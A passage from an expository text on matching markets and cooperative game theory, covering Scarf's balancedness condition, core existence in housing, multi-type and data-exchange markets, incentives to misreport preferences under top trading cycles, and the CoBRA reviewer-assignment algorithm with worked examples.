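where N is the group of all participants. In words, if every group in the family could meet its members' targets on its own, then everyone together can meet all the targets at once. Scarf proved that every balanced game has a non-empty core.

The three roommates fail this condition. Suppose each one's target is to do at least as well as sharing with her second choice. Any two can meet it by sharing, because one gets her first choice and the other her second. All three cannot meet it at once, because one must live alone. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a game that fails it may still have a core assignment.

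### Acceptable and unacceptable objects

Echenique and colleagues use Scarf's condition to prove that the core is never empty when preferences are dichotomous, meaning that each person cares only about how many acceptable objects she gets. Their proof takes a balanced family of groups that can all meet the targets and averages the groups' assignments according to their weights.

Suppose three people own one object each, and each accepts only the other two people's objects. Every pair can swap, which gives both members one acceptable object. With a weight of ½ on each pair, the average assignment is:

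| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Person 2 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Person 3 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Each row adds up to at least that person's target. No column adds up to more than 1, because a group can use an object only if its owner is a member, and the weights of the owner's groups add up to 1. But the objects are indivisible, so the fractions must become whole numbers.

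We can raise person 1's share of object 2 to a whole. Person 3 then loses her half of object 2 and takes the whole of object 1. Person 2 loses her half of object 1 and takes the whole of object 3, including the half that person 1 gives up. Every row and column still adds up to 1, and the resulting three-way trade meets all the targets. Echenique and colleagues show that adjustments of this kind always succeed with dichotomous preferences, because a person does not care which acceptable object she gets more of. If she valued one at 5 and another at 4, shifting half a unit from the first to the second would push her below her target.

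### Gains from trade

Echenique and colleagues' other existence theorem allows much richer preferences but restricts what groups can achieve. A market has *gains from trade* if, whatever assignments two groups could make separately, the merged group can make one that leaves each member at least as well off. Someone who belongs to both groups need only do as well as in the worse of her two results. If a market has gains from trade and nobody is indifferent between two different bundles, the core is not empty.

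The proof takes a balanced family whose groups can all meet the targets and merges the groups one at a time. Nobody falls below her target at any step, and the final group contains everyone, so Scarf's condition holds. The proof doesn't use the family's weights, which suggests that the assumption is strong.

Competition for an object can leave the core empty. In one example, three people each own a pair of shoes and must wear one left and one right. Persons 1 and 2 can gain by swapping right shoes, and so can persons 2 and 3. If all three trade together, person 1 still needs person 2's right shoe to do as well as in their swap. Person 3 then cannot have it, and the only other pair that would satisfy her includes the left shoe that person 1 is wearing. The core of this market is empty because the pairs keep breaking up, as the roommates do.

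However, a market can violate the assumption and still have a core. If two house owners both want a third owner's house most, and she would gladly swap with either, the two possible pairs cannot merge without leaving someone worse off. TTC still finds a core assignment. The theorem is therefore most useful where people rarely want the same objects.

Echenique and colleagues also extend TTC without relying on one-at-a-time trading. Each person's level starts at the value of her endowment. The procedure then computes the best she could get from a trade that gives each of her partners at least that partner's current level, and repeats the calculation with the new levels. Higher levels leave less for everyone else, so the levels swing up and down within a narrowing range until they settle. In a housing market, every two steps reproduce one round of TTC.

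When only pairs can trade, the procedure leads to a version of the bargaining set if people always want more, are never indifferent, and lose exactly what their partner gains when the two move from one efficient trade to another. If a pair objected to the resulting assignment, one of them would leave the other to trade with a third person.

### Why misreporting can pay

In a housing market, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under TTC, but this guarantee no longer holds once someone owns two objects. Fujita and colleagues describe someone who owns two laptops, A and B, prefers A to B, and also wants a desktop, C, that belongs to someone else. The desktop's owner would accept either laptop for it.

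Suppose both owners have lexicographic preferences. The laptop owner ranks the objects C, A, B, and the desktop owner ranks them A, B, C. Augmented TTC swaps C for A, and the laptop owner ends up with B and C. If she reports the ranking A, C, B instead, she keeps A in round 1 and then swaps B for C, so she ends up with the desktop and the better laptop. Hiding A and offering only B would have the same effect.

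No other rule for choosing core assignments would remove the reward for lying in this market. If the laptop owner tells that lie, the swap of B for C is the only core assignment. A rule that never rewards lying must therefore give her a bundle at least as good as A and C when she is honest, and every such bundle contains A. The desktop owner can also lie, by reporting values of 3 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C. He would then give up the desktop only for both laptops. The laptop owner would accept that trade because she ranks the desktop first, and it would be the only core assignment. The rule must therefore give him a bundle at least as good as both laptops when he is honest. Every such bundle also contains A, but only one owner can have it.

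In *Strategy-Proofness and Essentially Single-Valued Cores*, Sönmez (1999) proved in general that if at least one person owns more than one object and people may have any strict preferences over bundles, no rule can always be efficient, never leave anyone worse off than with her endowment, and never reward lying. Any rule that chooses from the strict core meets the first two requirements, so it must sometimes reward lying.

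He derived this from a result about a much wider class of assignment problems. A rule can have all three properties only if everyone is indifferent among all the assignments in the strict core. The proof takes any strict-core assignment and supposes that each person reports her endowment as the next best thing to what that assignment gives her. Any efficient assignment that leaves nobody worse off than with her endowment must then be one that everybody likes as much as the chosen one. Next, people switch back to honest reports one at a time. Each must do equally well before and after switching, since otherwise someone with one of the two preferences could gain by reporting the other. So when everyone is honest, the rule must still give each person something she likes as much as what the chosen assignment gives her. This holds for every strict-core assignment, so everyone must be indifferent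 among them.

Housing markets with strict rankings avoid the problem because their strict core contains a single assignment. The laptop market's strict core contains three assignments, because the laptop owner can give up A, B or both. The two owners disagree about which assignment is best.

Sönmez's result assumes that nobody is indifferent between her endowment and a different bundle. Sonoda, Fujita and colleagues (2014), in *Two Case Studies for Trading Multiple Indivisible Goods with Indifferences*, found a case without this assumption in which all three properties are compatible. In their example, someone has three tickets to different films showing at the same time. She uses the ticket she likes best and gets the same fixed refund for each of the others, so only her best ticket and the number of tickets matter to her. If a rule gives everyone as many objects as she brought, she can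 gain from lying only by getting a better top object, and under their version of TTC lying never gets her one.

Fujita and colleagues instead kept the strict core and asked how hard it is to find a useful lie. Even for someone who knows everybody else's rankings, it is NP-complete to decide whether any misreport under augmented TTC would help her. This protection is weak, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and the laptop owner's lie is easy to spot. More reassuringly, they showed that no misreport can get an owner an object she prefers to the best one she receives by being honest. The laptop owner gets the desktop either way, and her lie improves only the rest of her bundle. An owner also can't gain more by hiding objects or posing as several people than she could by misreporting, because some misreport would always give her the same bundle.

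### Asking only for a ranking of single objects

Reporting a whole tree of preferences would be impractical in most exchange schemes. Coreno and Feng study TTC when people report only a ranking of single objects and have responsive preferences over bundles. Participation is still safe because whenever someone gives up an object, she receives one she likes at least as much. With responsive preferences, her new bundle is therefore at least as good as her old one.

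The result need not be in the core. Suppose owner 1 has a and d, owner 2 has b and c, and both rank the objects a, b, c, d. TTC makes no trade, because nobody will give up an object for one she ranks lower. But responsive preferences allow owner 1 to prefer {b, c} and owner 2 to prefer {a, d}, in which case both would gain by swapping bundles. The same difficulty arose with one object against two, but here the bundles are the same size, so requiring people to keep the same number of objects does not remove it.

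TTC does rule out any ring of people who could each trade one object for another and all be better off. Such trades are easier to arrange than swaps of whole bundles, so ruling them out removes the most likely source of regret. Coreno and Feng show that, under conditionally lexicographic preferences, an allocation with no such ring is fully efficient, meaning that no exchange of any kind could help someone without hurting someone else. They also show that no larger class of preferences has this property.

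One simple kind of lie is a *truncation*, in which a person chooses a point in her ranking and moves everything below it that she does not own to the bottom. With responsive preferences, nobody gains by truncating under TTC. Among rules that use only single-object rankings, TTC is the only one under which nobody gains by truncating, nobody ends up worse off than with her endowment, and no beneficial ring of one-for-one trades remains.

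The other lie, *dropping*, moves just one object to the bottom of the list, and it can get an owner a better bundle. Suppose owner 1 has a and b and ranks the objects d, b, c, a, but prefers {b, c} to {a, d}. Owner 2 has c and ranks them d, b, c, a. Owner 3 has d and ranks them b, a, c, d. If everyone is honest, owner 1 trades b for d and keeps a. If she drops d to the bottom of her list, she keeps b, and then all three trade in a ring that brings her c, so she ends up with {b, c}.

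Coreno and Feng prove that no rule based on single-object rankings can avoid this and keep both of the other guarantees. Still, under TTC no one can gain from an obvious lie, meaning one that improves the best or the worst result a person could get. Owner 1 would have to know the others' rankings to see that lying would help her.

### Receiving as many as you give

Some exchanges require everyone to receive as many objects as she gives. Student exchange programmes need this to stay fair, and Coreno and Feng cite research by Umut Dur and Utku Ünver on programmes that failed because of lasting imbalances. In shift exchanges, a worker's contract may specify her number of shifts.

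In *Balanced Exchange in a Multi-Unit Shapley-Scarf Market*, Biró, Klijn and Pápai (2026) study a market in which each participant owns several identical units of a good that only she supplies, as a university might have several places to offer. People have responsive preferences and must receive as many units as they give. In general, no rule in this market can at once be efficient, leave nobody worse off and never reward lying. But for certain combinations of the numbers of units people own, a version of TTC meets all three requirements, and it is the only rule that does.

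For other combinations, they propose dividing everyone's units among several smaller markets, running TTC separately in each, and adding up the results. Nobody loses by taking part, and nobody can gain by lying. But people cannot trade across markets, even when everyone involved would benefit. Coreno and Feng consider such rules severely inefficient. If endowments need not be protected, the usual way to get efficiency and honesty is to let people choose in turn, largely ignoring who brought what. *Serial Rules in a Multi-Unit Shapley-Scarf Market* (2022) adds limits to this method so that nobody ends up worse off than she began.

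### Goods that can be copied

Someone who shares a dataset still has it, unlike someone who gives up a shift or a laptop. *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (Song, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) considers organisations that let one another train machine-learning models on any fraction of their data. Each benefits from the data it receives but suffers some harm, such as lost privacy, from sharing its own. The core is never empty if additional data brings diminishing returns and each further unit shared does at least as much harm as the last. The proof uses Scarf's condition, and fractional results are acceptable because an organisation can share, say, half its data. If either assumption fails, the core can be empty. In one example with three organisations, data is useful only when nearly complete, and sharing with two others at once does too much harm to be worthwhile.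 The organisations can therefore benefit only by sharing in pairs, and each pair breaks up in favour of another. Deciding whether the core is empty is NP-hard in general, and finding a core exchange can be hard even when one must exist, although in simulations the number of steps needed grew only in proportion to the number of organisations.

Copying can also harm people without taking anything from them. *Pairwise Exchanges of Freely Replicable Goods with Negative Externalities* (Yang and Kandasamy, 2026) gives an example of three close rivals with one dataset each. Each rival's result is the number of datasets she holds, minus 0.9 for each dataset that each of the others holds. They start at 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8. Any two can gain 0.1 each by swapping copies, but the swap lowers the third's result by 1.8. Once everyone has traded with everyone, each is at 3 − 2.7 − 2.7 = −2.4. All three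 would like to return to the start, but from there any two would begin trading again. Yang and Kandasamy argue that the core suits such markets badly. A group may gain by leaving only because less sharing takes place, and its members may then want to trade with outsiders. They require instead that no two participants could still gain by trading with each other.

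## A house and a car each

People often hold objects of several types and need exactly one of each. Feng (2023), in *Efficiency in Multiple-Type Housing Markets*, imagines ten students who each have to present a paper to their class. Each starts with a randomly assigned paper and date, and some would prefer another topic, an earlier date or both. Doctors who take turns on emergency duty could likewise trade their months and their locations in the hospital. Researchers usually describe the problem as a market in houses and cars, where everyone owns one of each and must end up with one of each. A group that leaves the market may redistribute its members' houses and cars as long as every member gets one of each.

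If people traded only houses, or only cars, TTC would find a core assignment. With both types in the market, the core can be empty even for three people.

### Three trades in a circle

In the shoe market of Echenique and colleagues, which came up briefly in the last section, the two types are left shoes (ℓ) and right shoes (r). Each person owns the two shoes with her own number and likes only two pairs better than her own. Here are their rankings, best first:

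| Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ and r₂ | ℓ₂ and r₃ | ℓ₁ and r₃ |
| ℓ₃ and r₁ | ℓ₂ and r₁ | ℓ₃ and r₂ |
| ℓ₁ and r₁ (own) | ℓ₂ and r₂ (own) | ℓ₃ and r₃ (own) |

Anyone who received a pair missing from her column would block by keeping her own. This leaves very few possibilities. If person 1 gets ℓ₁ and r₂, for instance, person 3 can have neither of those shoes and must keep her own pair, so person 2 gets ℓ₂ and r₁. Working through the other cases in the same way gives four assignments:

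- Persons 1 and 2 swap right shoes. Persons 2 and 3 block by swapping right shoes with each other, which gives 2 her favourite pair and 3 something better than her own.
- Persons 2 and 3 swap right shoes. Persons 1 and 3 block by swapping left shoes, which gives 3 her favourite pair.
- Persons 1 and 3 swap left shoes. Persons 1 and 2 block by swapping right shoes, which gives 1 her favourite pair.
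- Nobody trades. Any two people block.

This is the three-roommates problem again, with trading in place of sharing a room. A three-way trade does not help, because if they passed the right shoes around the circle, persons 1 and 2 would get their favourite pairs, but person 3 would get ℓ₃ and r₁, which she likes less than her own pair.

No additive values fit these preferences. Person 1 prefers ℓ₁ and r₂ to her own pair, so r₂ would have to be worth more to her than r₁. She also prefers ℓ₃ and r₁ to her own pair, so ℓ₃ would have to be worth more than ℓ₁. Then ℓ₃ and r₂ together would be worth more than her own pair, yet she likes them less, perhaps because they don't match. Person 3's preferences conflict with additive values in the same way over ℓ₁ and r₂.

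If persons 1 and 3 had additive preferences, and the other comparisons stayed as they are, the circle would break. Person 1 would like ℓ₃ and r₂ best, and could get them by swapping left shoes with person 3 and right shoes with person 2. Person 2 would then have ℓ₂ and r₁, and person 3 would have ℓ₁ and r₃, so everyone would gain. No group could block this allocation. Person 1 would already have her favorite pair, and persons 2 and 3 could not both gain without her, because person 3 would have to give up ℓ₁.

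### Four people with additive values

In *On the Shapley-Scarf Economy* (2000), Konishi, Quint and Wako proved that the core is never empty when there are three people, two types of good and strict additive preferences. They also found a four-person market whose core is empty. Echenique and colleagues give the following values for that market, where each person again owns the house and car with her number.

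| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 | House 4 | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 | Own house and car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Person 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Person 4 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The ties are harmless, because they occur only between combinations that are worse than what the person already owns.

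We can find the core by starting with house 1. Only persons 1 and 2 can take it without ending up worse off than with their own house and car, and each would need car 1 as well.

Suppose person 2 takes them. Person 1 then needs house 4 and car 2. Person 3 needs house 3, so person 4 gets house 2 and needs car 4 to go with it. Person 3 keeps what she had.

Suppose instead that person 1 keeps house 1 and car 1. Person 2 then has to keep house 2. She can swap cars with person 3, in which case person 4 keeps her own house and car. If she keeps her car instead, persons 3 and 4 can either swap both house and car or not trade at all.

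That makes four assignments, and a group blocks each of them:

| Assignment | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Who blocks, and what they get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trades | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 and 3 swap cars and get 7 and 8 |
| 2 and 3 swap cars | 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1, 2 and 4 trade and get 5, 8 and 7 |
| 1, 2 and 4 trade | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 and 4 swap house and car and get 7 and 8 |
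| 3 and 4 swap house and car | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 2 and 3 swap cars and get 7 and 8 |

The cycle from the roommate problem appears here too. Person 2 does better with 4 than with 3, person 3 does better with 2 than with 4, and person 4 does better with 3 than with 2. Person 1 is only a go-between for persons 2 and 4, who have nothing to offer each other directly but can make a three-way trade with her.

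Wako and Quint (2003), in *Two Examples in a Market with Two Types of Indivisible Good*, explain that the core is never empty when values are additive and people can pay each other, because the problem splits into one market for houses and one for cars. Suppose the numbers above are sums of money. The assignment with the highest total gives person 1 house 4 and car 2, person 2 house 2 and car 1, person 3 house 3 and car 4, and person 4 house 1 and car 3. These are worth 5, 10, 10 and 3. Person 4 has lost half of what she started with, but person 2 can pay her 2 and person 3 can pay her 3, which leaves the four with 5, 8, 7 and 8. No group could get a higher total by itself. Persons 3 and 4, for example, could get at most 15 between them, which is what they already have.

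### Running TTC once for each type

With additive preferences, people can rank houses without knowing which car they will get, and vice versa. Economists call any preferences with this property *separable*. Separability makes it possible to run TTC once for houses and once for cars. Each run ends in the strict core of its own market, but the combined result can lie outside the core.

Feng gives an example with two people. Person 1 would like person 2's house but prefers her own car. Person 2 would like person 1's car but prefers her own house. Running TTC separately for houses and cars produces no trade, because person 2 keeps her house and person 1 keeps her car. Suppose each would gain 3 from the object she wants and lose 1 on the other. Swapping both would make each better off by 2, so they block the result. The full swap is the only core assignment. Separate runs cannot find it because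 neither can offset a loss on one type with a gain on the other.

The same thing happens in the four-person market. When TTC is run twice, persons 2 and 3 swap cars, and persons 1, 2 and 4 then block this outcome. In their trade, person 1 gives up her favourite car to get a better house, and person 2 gives up her favourite house to get a better car.

### How hard it is to tell whether the core is empty

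Cechlárová proved in *On the Complexity of the Shapley-Scarf Economy with Several Types of Goods* (2009) that deciding whether the core is empty is NP-hard with two types of goods and strict preferences.

Her proof turns a well-known hard problem in logic into a market. The problem is to decide, given a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", whether each variable can be made true or false so that every clause holds. Each clause becomes four people with the preferences from the four-person market above, except that three of them have a new first choice, swapping cars with a particular outsider. Unless at least one of the three gets her first choice, some group among the four always blocks. Each variable becomes six people who can settle in only two ways, one for "true" and one for "false". Either way, two of the six remain free to swap cars, and they are the outsiders for the clauses that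 this choice satisfies. The market therefore has a core assignment exactly when all the clauses can hold together. Three variables and four clauses make a market of 34 people.

Cechlárová also showed that a simpler question is hard. With two types, it is NP-complete to decide whether some assignment makes everyone strictly better off than they are with their own house and car. She left open whether the question about the core is equally hard with additive preferences.

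### When one type always matters more

Adalı, Sikdar and Xia (2016), in *Mechanism Design for Multi-Type Housing Markets*, found that a strict core assignment always exists if everyone has lexicographic preferences over types. Someone who cares most about houses, for example, compares any two combinations by the house and looks at the car only if the house is the same. Her ranking of cars may depend on which house she gets, so she might want an estate car with a country cottage and a small car with a city flat. Other people may care most about cars.

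Their procedure, *multi-type TTC*, resembles the augmented TTC of the last section. Among the types she still lacks, each person picks the one that matters most to her and points to the best remaining object of that type. The people in a cycle take the objects they point to. Those objects leave the market, but each person stays until she has one object of every type.

Suppose that, of the two people who each wanted only one of the other's objects, person 1 cares most about houses and person 2 about cars. In the first round, person 1 points to house 2 and person 2 points to car 1. This forms a cycle, so they trade house 2 for car 1. In the second round, person 1 still needs a car and person 2 a house, and only car 2 and house 1 are left. They end up with the full swap, which separate runs of TTC did not produce.

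The result is always in the strict core, by much the same proof as for augmented TTC, but the condition on preferences is restrictive. Someone who puts houses first would accept any car in exchange for a slightly better house. Person 2 in the four-person market puts neither houses nor cars first, because she would move from house 2 to house 1 to get car 1 but would not move to house 3 to get it.

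Multi-type TTC also rewards one kind of lie. In an example by Adalı and colleagues, three people all care most about houses:

- Person 1 wants house 2 and ranks the cars 3, 1, 2.
- Person 2 wants house 3 and car 2.
- Person 3 wants house 1 and ranks the cars 3, 1, 2.

If everyone is honest, they trade houses in a ring and each keeps her own car. If person 1 pretends to care most about cars, she points to car 3 in the first round while person 3 points to house 1, and the two trade. Person 1 still gets house 2 in the next round, and she also has her favourite car. Person 3 ends up with car 1.

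Both results are in the strict core. Person 3 cannot insist on keeping car 3, because she would lose house 1, which matters more to her. Unlike in housing markets with strict rankings, the strict core here contains more than one assignment, and persons 1 and 3 disagree about which is better.

If people cannot lie about which type matters most to them, no group can gain under the rule by misreporting the rest of its preferences. If they can lie about that too, and there are at least three people and two types, no rule can always be efficient, leave nobody worse off than with her endowment and never reward lying. Adalı and colleagues proved that this holds even if all preferences are lexicographic and separable. Konishi and colleagues had already shown it for additive preferences.

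Multi-type TTC finds one strict core assignment quickly, but deciding whether a given assignment is in the strict core is coNP-complete, even when there are only two types and everyone cares most about the same one. Sikdar, Adalı and Xia later extended their version of TTC to people who own and receive several objects of each type, in *Mechanism Design for Multi-Type Housing Markets with Acceptable Bundles*.

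### Acceptable houses and acceptable cars

Echenique and colleagues proved that the core is also never empty, however many types there are, if people have dichotomous preferences within each type. Each person finds some houses and some cars acceptable, and cares only about how many of her objects are acceptable. With two types, she can have zero, one or two acceptable objects. That gives her three levels, as many as persons 2, 3 and 4 reach in the circle above, but with these preferences the core is still never empty.

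Their proof again uses Scarf's condition, but rounding the fractions to whole numbers is harder here because nobody may hold two objects of the same type. Someone promised an acceptable house and an acceptable car must not end up with two acceptable houses.

The result does not extend to the strict core, even with a single type. Dichotomous preferences allow ties like those in the housing market where two owners competed for house 2, and such ties can leave the strict core empty.

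### Weaker forms of stability

When the core may be empty, one option is to use a weaker condition. *Barter markets, indivisibilities, and Markovian core* (Fujishige and Yang, 2021) does this by not letting people take back what they brought. An assignment is in its *Markovian core* if nobody is worse off than with her endowment and no group can gain by trading the objects its members hold now. Such an assignment always exists, because people who start from their endowments must eventually run out of trades that help someone and hurt nobody.

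This requirement is much weaker than the core's. A trade of current holdings leaves everyone outside the group with what she had, so the strict version of the Markovian core contains every efficient assignment that leaves nobody worse off than she was with her endowment. In the shoe market, all three trades qualify. If swaps are final, it is sensible to predict that any of the three could happen, because the first pair to agree determines the outcome. For example, once persons 1 and 2 have swapped right shoes, person 2 no longer has the shoe that person 3 wants. If people can undo their trades, the cycle of trades starts again.

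The *coordinate-wise core* keeps endowments but considers each type separately. An assignment belongs to it if its assignment of houses is in the strict core of the house market and its assignment of cars is in the strict core of the car market. When preferences are separable and strict, there is exactly one such assignment, and running TTC once for each type finds it. This assignment rules out every objection in which a group trades only houses or only cars. If everyone also has lexicographic preferences with the same type first, multi-type TTC gives the same assignment, which is therefore also in the strict core of the whole market.

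In the example with two people, where type-by-type TTC makes no trade, they could get the full swap by both pretending to want everything the other owns. But person 1 would be tempted to break this agreement. If she reports honestly while person 2 keeps to it, she gets house 2 and keeps car 1, her best possible outcome, and person 2 is left with the house and the car she likes less. Feng (2023), in *Endowments-swapping-proofness and Efficiency in Multiple-Type Housing Markets*, credits Jun Wako with proving in 2005 that type-by-type TTC is coalition-proof, which roughly means that the only joint lies that help the liars are ones they would be tempted to break.

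Feng recently proved that when preferences are separable, type-by-type TTC is the only rule that leaves nobody worse off than with her endowment, never rewards an individual for lying, and never misses an improvement that people could make by trading objects of one type. With these preferences, it is also the only rule that meets the first two requirements and gives no pair a reason to swap only their houses or only their cars before the procedure begins. If pairs may swap any part of their endowments in advance, no rule meets these last three requirements.

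Feng, Klaus and Klijn (2024), in *Characterizing the typewise top-trading-cycles mechanism for multiple-type housing markets*, replaced the efficiency requirement with a much weaker one, that everyone gets her favourite combination whenever this is possible for everyone at once. They also required that nobody can change what others receive without changing what she receives herself. With lexicographic preferences, type-by-type TTC is again the only rule that meets the requirements.

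These results do not cover the shoe market, where the value of a left shoe depends on the right one. When strict preferences are unrestricted, no rule can protect endowments, never reward lying and always give everyone her favourite combination when that is possible. Feng shows that using TTC to trade only whole endowments, house and car together, is the only rule that protects endowments, never rewards an individual or a group for lying, and never leaves two people who would both gain by swapping everything they received. In the shoe market this rule makes no trades, because nobody wants both of another person's shoes.

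## Authors who review each other's papers

Many academic conferences ask the people who submit papers to review other submissions. Each author offers her time as a reviewer and needs reviewers for her own papers. Since she cannot review those herself, she benefits only if other people take part. Aziz, Micha and Shah (2023), in *Group Fairness in Peer Review*, treated reviewing as an exchange among authors. They proved that the core is never empty, even with additive preferences, which can leave it empty in a market for houses and cars.

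Large conferences attract papers from many research communities, and a small community's papers may go to reviewers who know little about the subject. Some researchers want to split these conferences into smaller ones. Aziz and colleagues would rather keep them together, because ideas that cross fields need reviewers from several fields. They look for an assignment of reviewers that no community could improve on by starting its own conference. The core covers every possible group, so it also protects communities that nobody has identified yet.

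### The model

Every paper needs kₚ reviewers, every author can do up to kₐ reviews, and nobody may review her own paper. Each paper has one author, and author i submits mᵢ papers. The model requires

mᵢ × kₚ ≤ kₐ

for every author, so she must be willing to do as many reviews as her own papers need. If papers need three reviews and authors do at most six, nobody can submit more than two papers.

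A valid assignment always exists under this condition if there are more than kₚ authors. Suppose the authors sit in a circle and each sends all her papers to the next kₚ people. Everyone then receives papers from kₚ authors, none of whom has more than kₐ/kₚ papers, so nobody gets more than kₐ.

For each of her papers, an author ranks all the other authors as reviewers. She may care about their expertise or about how kind they are likely to be. She does not care which papers she reviews.

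A group that leaves can take any of its members' papers with it. In a restricted assignment, kₚ members of the group review each of these papers, and the limits on workload and self-review still apply. The group therefore needs at least kₚ + 1 members. This means no author can block alone, unlike a person in a housing market, who can block by keeping her house.

### Comparing sets of reviewers

The ranking covers individual reviewers, but a paper usually gets several, and an author may have several papers. Aziz and colleagues assume only two properties of the preference extension instead of choosing a particular one.

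*Order separability* concerns one paper. Let S₁, S₂ and S₃ be sets of reviewers with no members in common, where S₁ and S₂ are the same size and not empty. If the author ranks everyone in S₁ above everyone in S₂, then

S₁ ∪ S₃ ≻ S₂ ∪ S₃,

where ≻ means that she strictly prefers the first set. In other words, she ignores the reviewers that two sets share and compares the rest. If all the remaining reviewers in one set rank above all those in the other, she prefers that set.

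Additive preferences, including lexicographic ones, have this property. For example, an author who ranks four reviewers a, b, c, d from best to worst must prefer {a, c} to {b, d}, since replacing b with a and then d with c improves the set each time.

An author whose paper applies machine learning to medicine might violate order separability. Suppose she ranks two machine-learning experts first and second and a doctor third, but would rather have the first expert and the doctor than both experts. The two sets differ only in the second expert and the doctor, so order separability requires her to prefer the two experts. An author who judges a set only by its weakest reviewer also violates it. If she ranks a above b and b above d, she is indifferent between {a, d} and {b, d}, but order separability requires her to prefer {a, d}.

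For strict rankings, order separability is the same requirement as responsiveness, since larger sets can be compared by swapping one reviewer at a time.

*Consistency* is a condition on an author's preferences across her papers. Let R be the conference's assignment and R̂ a restricted assignment for a group she might join. If she likes the reviewers under R at least as much as those under R̂ for each paper she would bring to the group, then she must like R at least as much as R̂ overall.

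An author's preferences satisfy consistency if she adds up scores across her papers. Consistency fails if she wants the same person to read her two companion papers, since she may prefer one mediocre reviewer for both to two different excellent reviewers. It also fails if she would rather withdraw a paper than let a hostile reviewer see it, since she could gain by leaving with only her other paper, even if that paper's reviewers stayed the same.

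### Three authors and one stranded paper

Suppose three authors have one paper each, and each paper needs one review and each author can do one. Authors 1 and 2 are each other's first choice of reviewer, and author 3's first choice is author 1. If TTC pairs 1 with 2, nobody is left to review author 3's paper. In a housing market, author 3 would keep her own house, but she cannot review her own paper.

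Only two assignments are valid, and both are three-way cycles:

- 2 reviews 1's paper, 3 reviews 2's, and 1 reviews 3's.
- 1 reviews 2's paper, 3 reviews 1's, and 2 reviews 3's.

Both assignments are in the core. In the first, author 1 has her favourite reviewer, so she has no reason to join a group that leaves. Authors 2 and 3 could leave without her, but 3 would then review 2's paper, as she already does, so 2 would gain nothing. The same argument applies to the second assignment, with authors 1 and 2 exchanged.

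But the strict core is empty. In the first assignment, author 2 would gain by leaving with author 1, who would be no worse off. In the second, author 1 would gain by leaving with author 2. No author is indifferent between any two reviewers, which in a housing market would guarantee a strict core assignment.

The difficulty disappears if everyone can do two reviews. Authors 1 and 2 can then review each other's papers, and author 1 can also review author 3's, so everyone gets her first choice.

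### How CoBRA works

Aziz and colleagues' algorithm, *CoBRA* (Core-Based Reviewer Assignment), has a trading stage and a repair stage. It needs only rankings of individual reviewers. If authors submit different numbers of papers, it adds dummy papers until each author has the same number, m.

In the trading stage, each author with an unfinished paper picks one and points to her favourite among the people who are not yet reviewing it and still have time. When a cycle forms, each author in it gets the reviewer she points to. Authors whose papers all have enough reviewers point to anyone who is still unfinished, so they can take on more reviews if they have time. The stage ends when no cycles are left.

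If some papers are still short of reviewers, CoBRA changes the reviewers of only kₚ + 1 authors, the unfinished ones and the last few to finish. First, unfinished authors review each other's papers in cycles wherever possible, regardless of their rankings. Then, one at a time, each author who still needs a reviewer takes over reviewing a fully reviewed paper by someone else in this group, and the reviewer she replaces reviews her paper instead.

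Suppose CoBRA counts author 2 as the last of the three authors above to finish. Author 3 takes over reviewing author 2's paper from author 1, and author 1 reviews author 3's paper. This gives the first of the two cycles.

Aziz and colleagues also work through an example with six authors, one paper each, three reviews per paper and three reviews per author:

| Author | Top choices, in order | Reviewers after trading | Reviewers after repair |
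|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 5 | 2, 5, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3 | 3, 5, 6 |
| 5 | 6, 4 | 4, 6 | 1, 4, 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 4 |

Authors 1, 2 and 3 trade in a ring twice. Then 1 and 4 trade, then 2, 5 and 6, and finally 3, 5 and 4. Authors 1, 2 and 3 now have no time left. Author 5 still needs a reviewer, but 4 and 6, the only others with time, are already reviewing her paper, so trading stops.

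In the repair, authors 4 and 6 first review each other's papers. Author 6 then takes over author 3's paper from author 1, who reviews author 6's paper instead. Finally, author 5 takes over author 4's paper from author 1, who reviews author 5's paper instead. The repair leaves authors 3 and 4 worse off, since both lose their favourite reviewer.

Still, no group wants to leave. A group needs at least four members, and authors 1 and 2 already have their three favourites. The only possible group is therefore authors 3, 4, 5 and 6, but author 3 would have to exchange reviewer 2 for reviewer 4, whom she likes less.

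CoBRA needs the repair only when kₐ, the most reviews an author can do, equals m × kₚ. Finished authors have, as a group, done exactly as many reviews as they received. Each did at least m × kₚ, so each did exactly that many. Trading can stop early only if some of them have reached their review limit, which must then be m × kₚ. For example, if everyone submits one paper, papers need three reviews and authors do up to four, the trading stage completes the assignment.

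### Why no group wants to leave

The proof relies on the fact that an author who has not finished always has time for another review. In each trade she receives one review and does one, so until she finishes she has done exactly as many as she has received. She needs m × kₚ reviews to finish, and this is at most kₐ, so until then she has done fewer than kₐ.

Suppose a group wants to leave, and let Ann be the first member to finish. Assume for now that the repair did not affect her papers. No other member had finished while she was choosing, so they all still had time, and she could have had any of them as a reviewer.

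Now take one of Ann's papers. If she left, it would lose some of its reviewers and gain an equal number from the group. Suppose it would lose Cat and gain Bea. When Ann pointed to Cat, Bea had time and was not yet reviewing the paper, so Ann would have pointed to Bea if she ranked her above Cat. Hence Ann ranks every reviewer the paper would lose above every reviewer it would gain. By order separability, she likes its present reviewers at least as much as the ones the group would give it. This holds for each paper she might take along, so by consistency she does not gain by leaving, and the group cannot block without her.

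The argument covers every group with a member whose papers the repair cannot change. Only one other group is large enough to run a conference, and it consists of the kₚ + 1 authors whose papers the repair can change. If they left, each would review all the others' papers.

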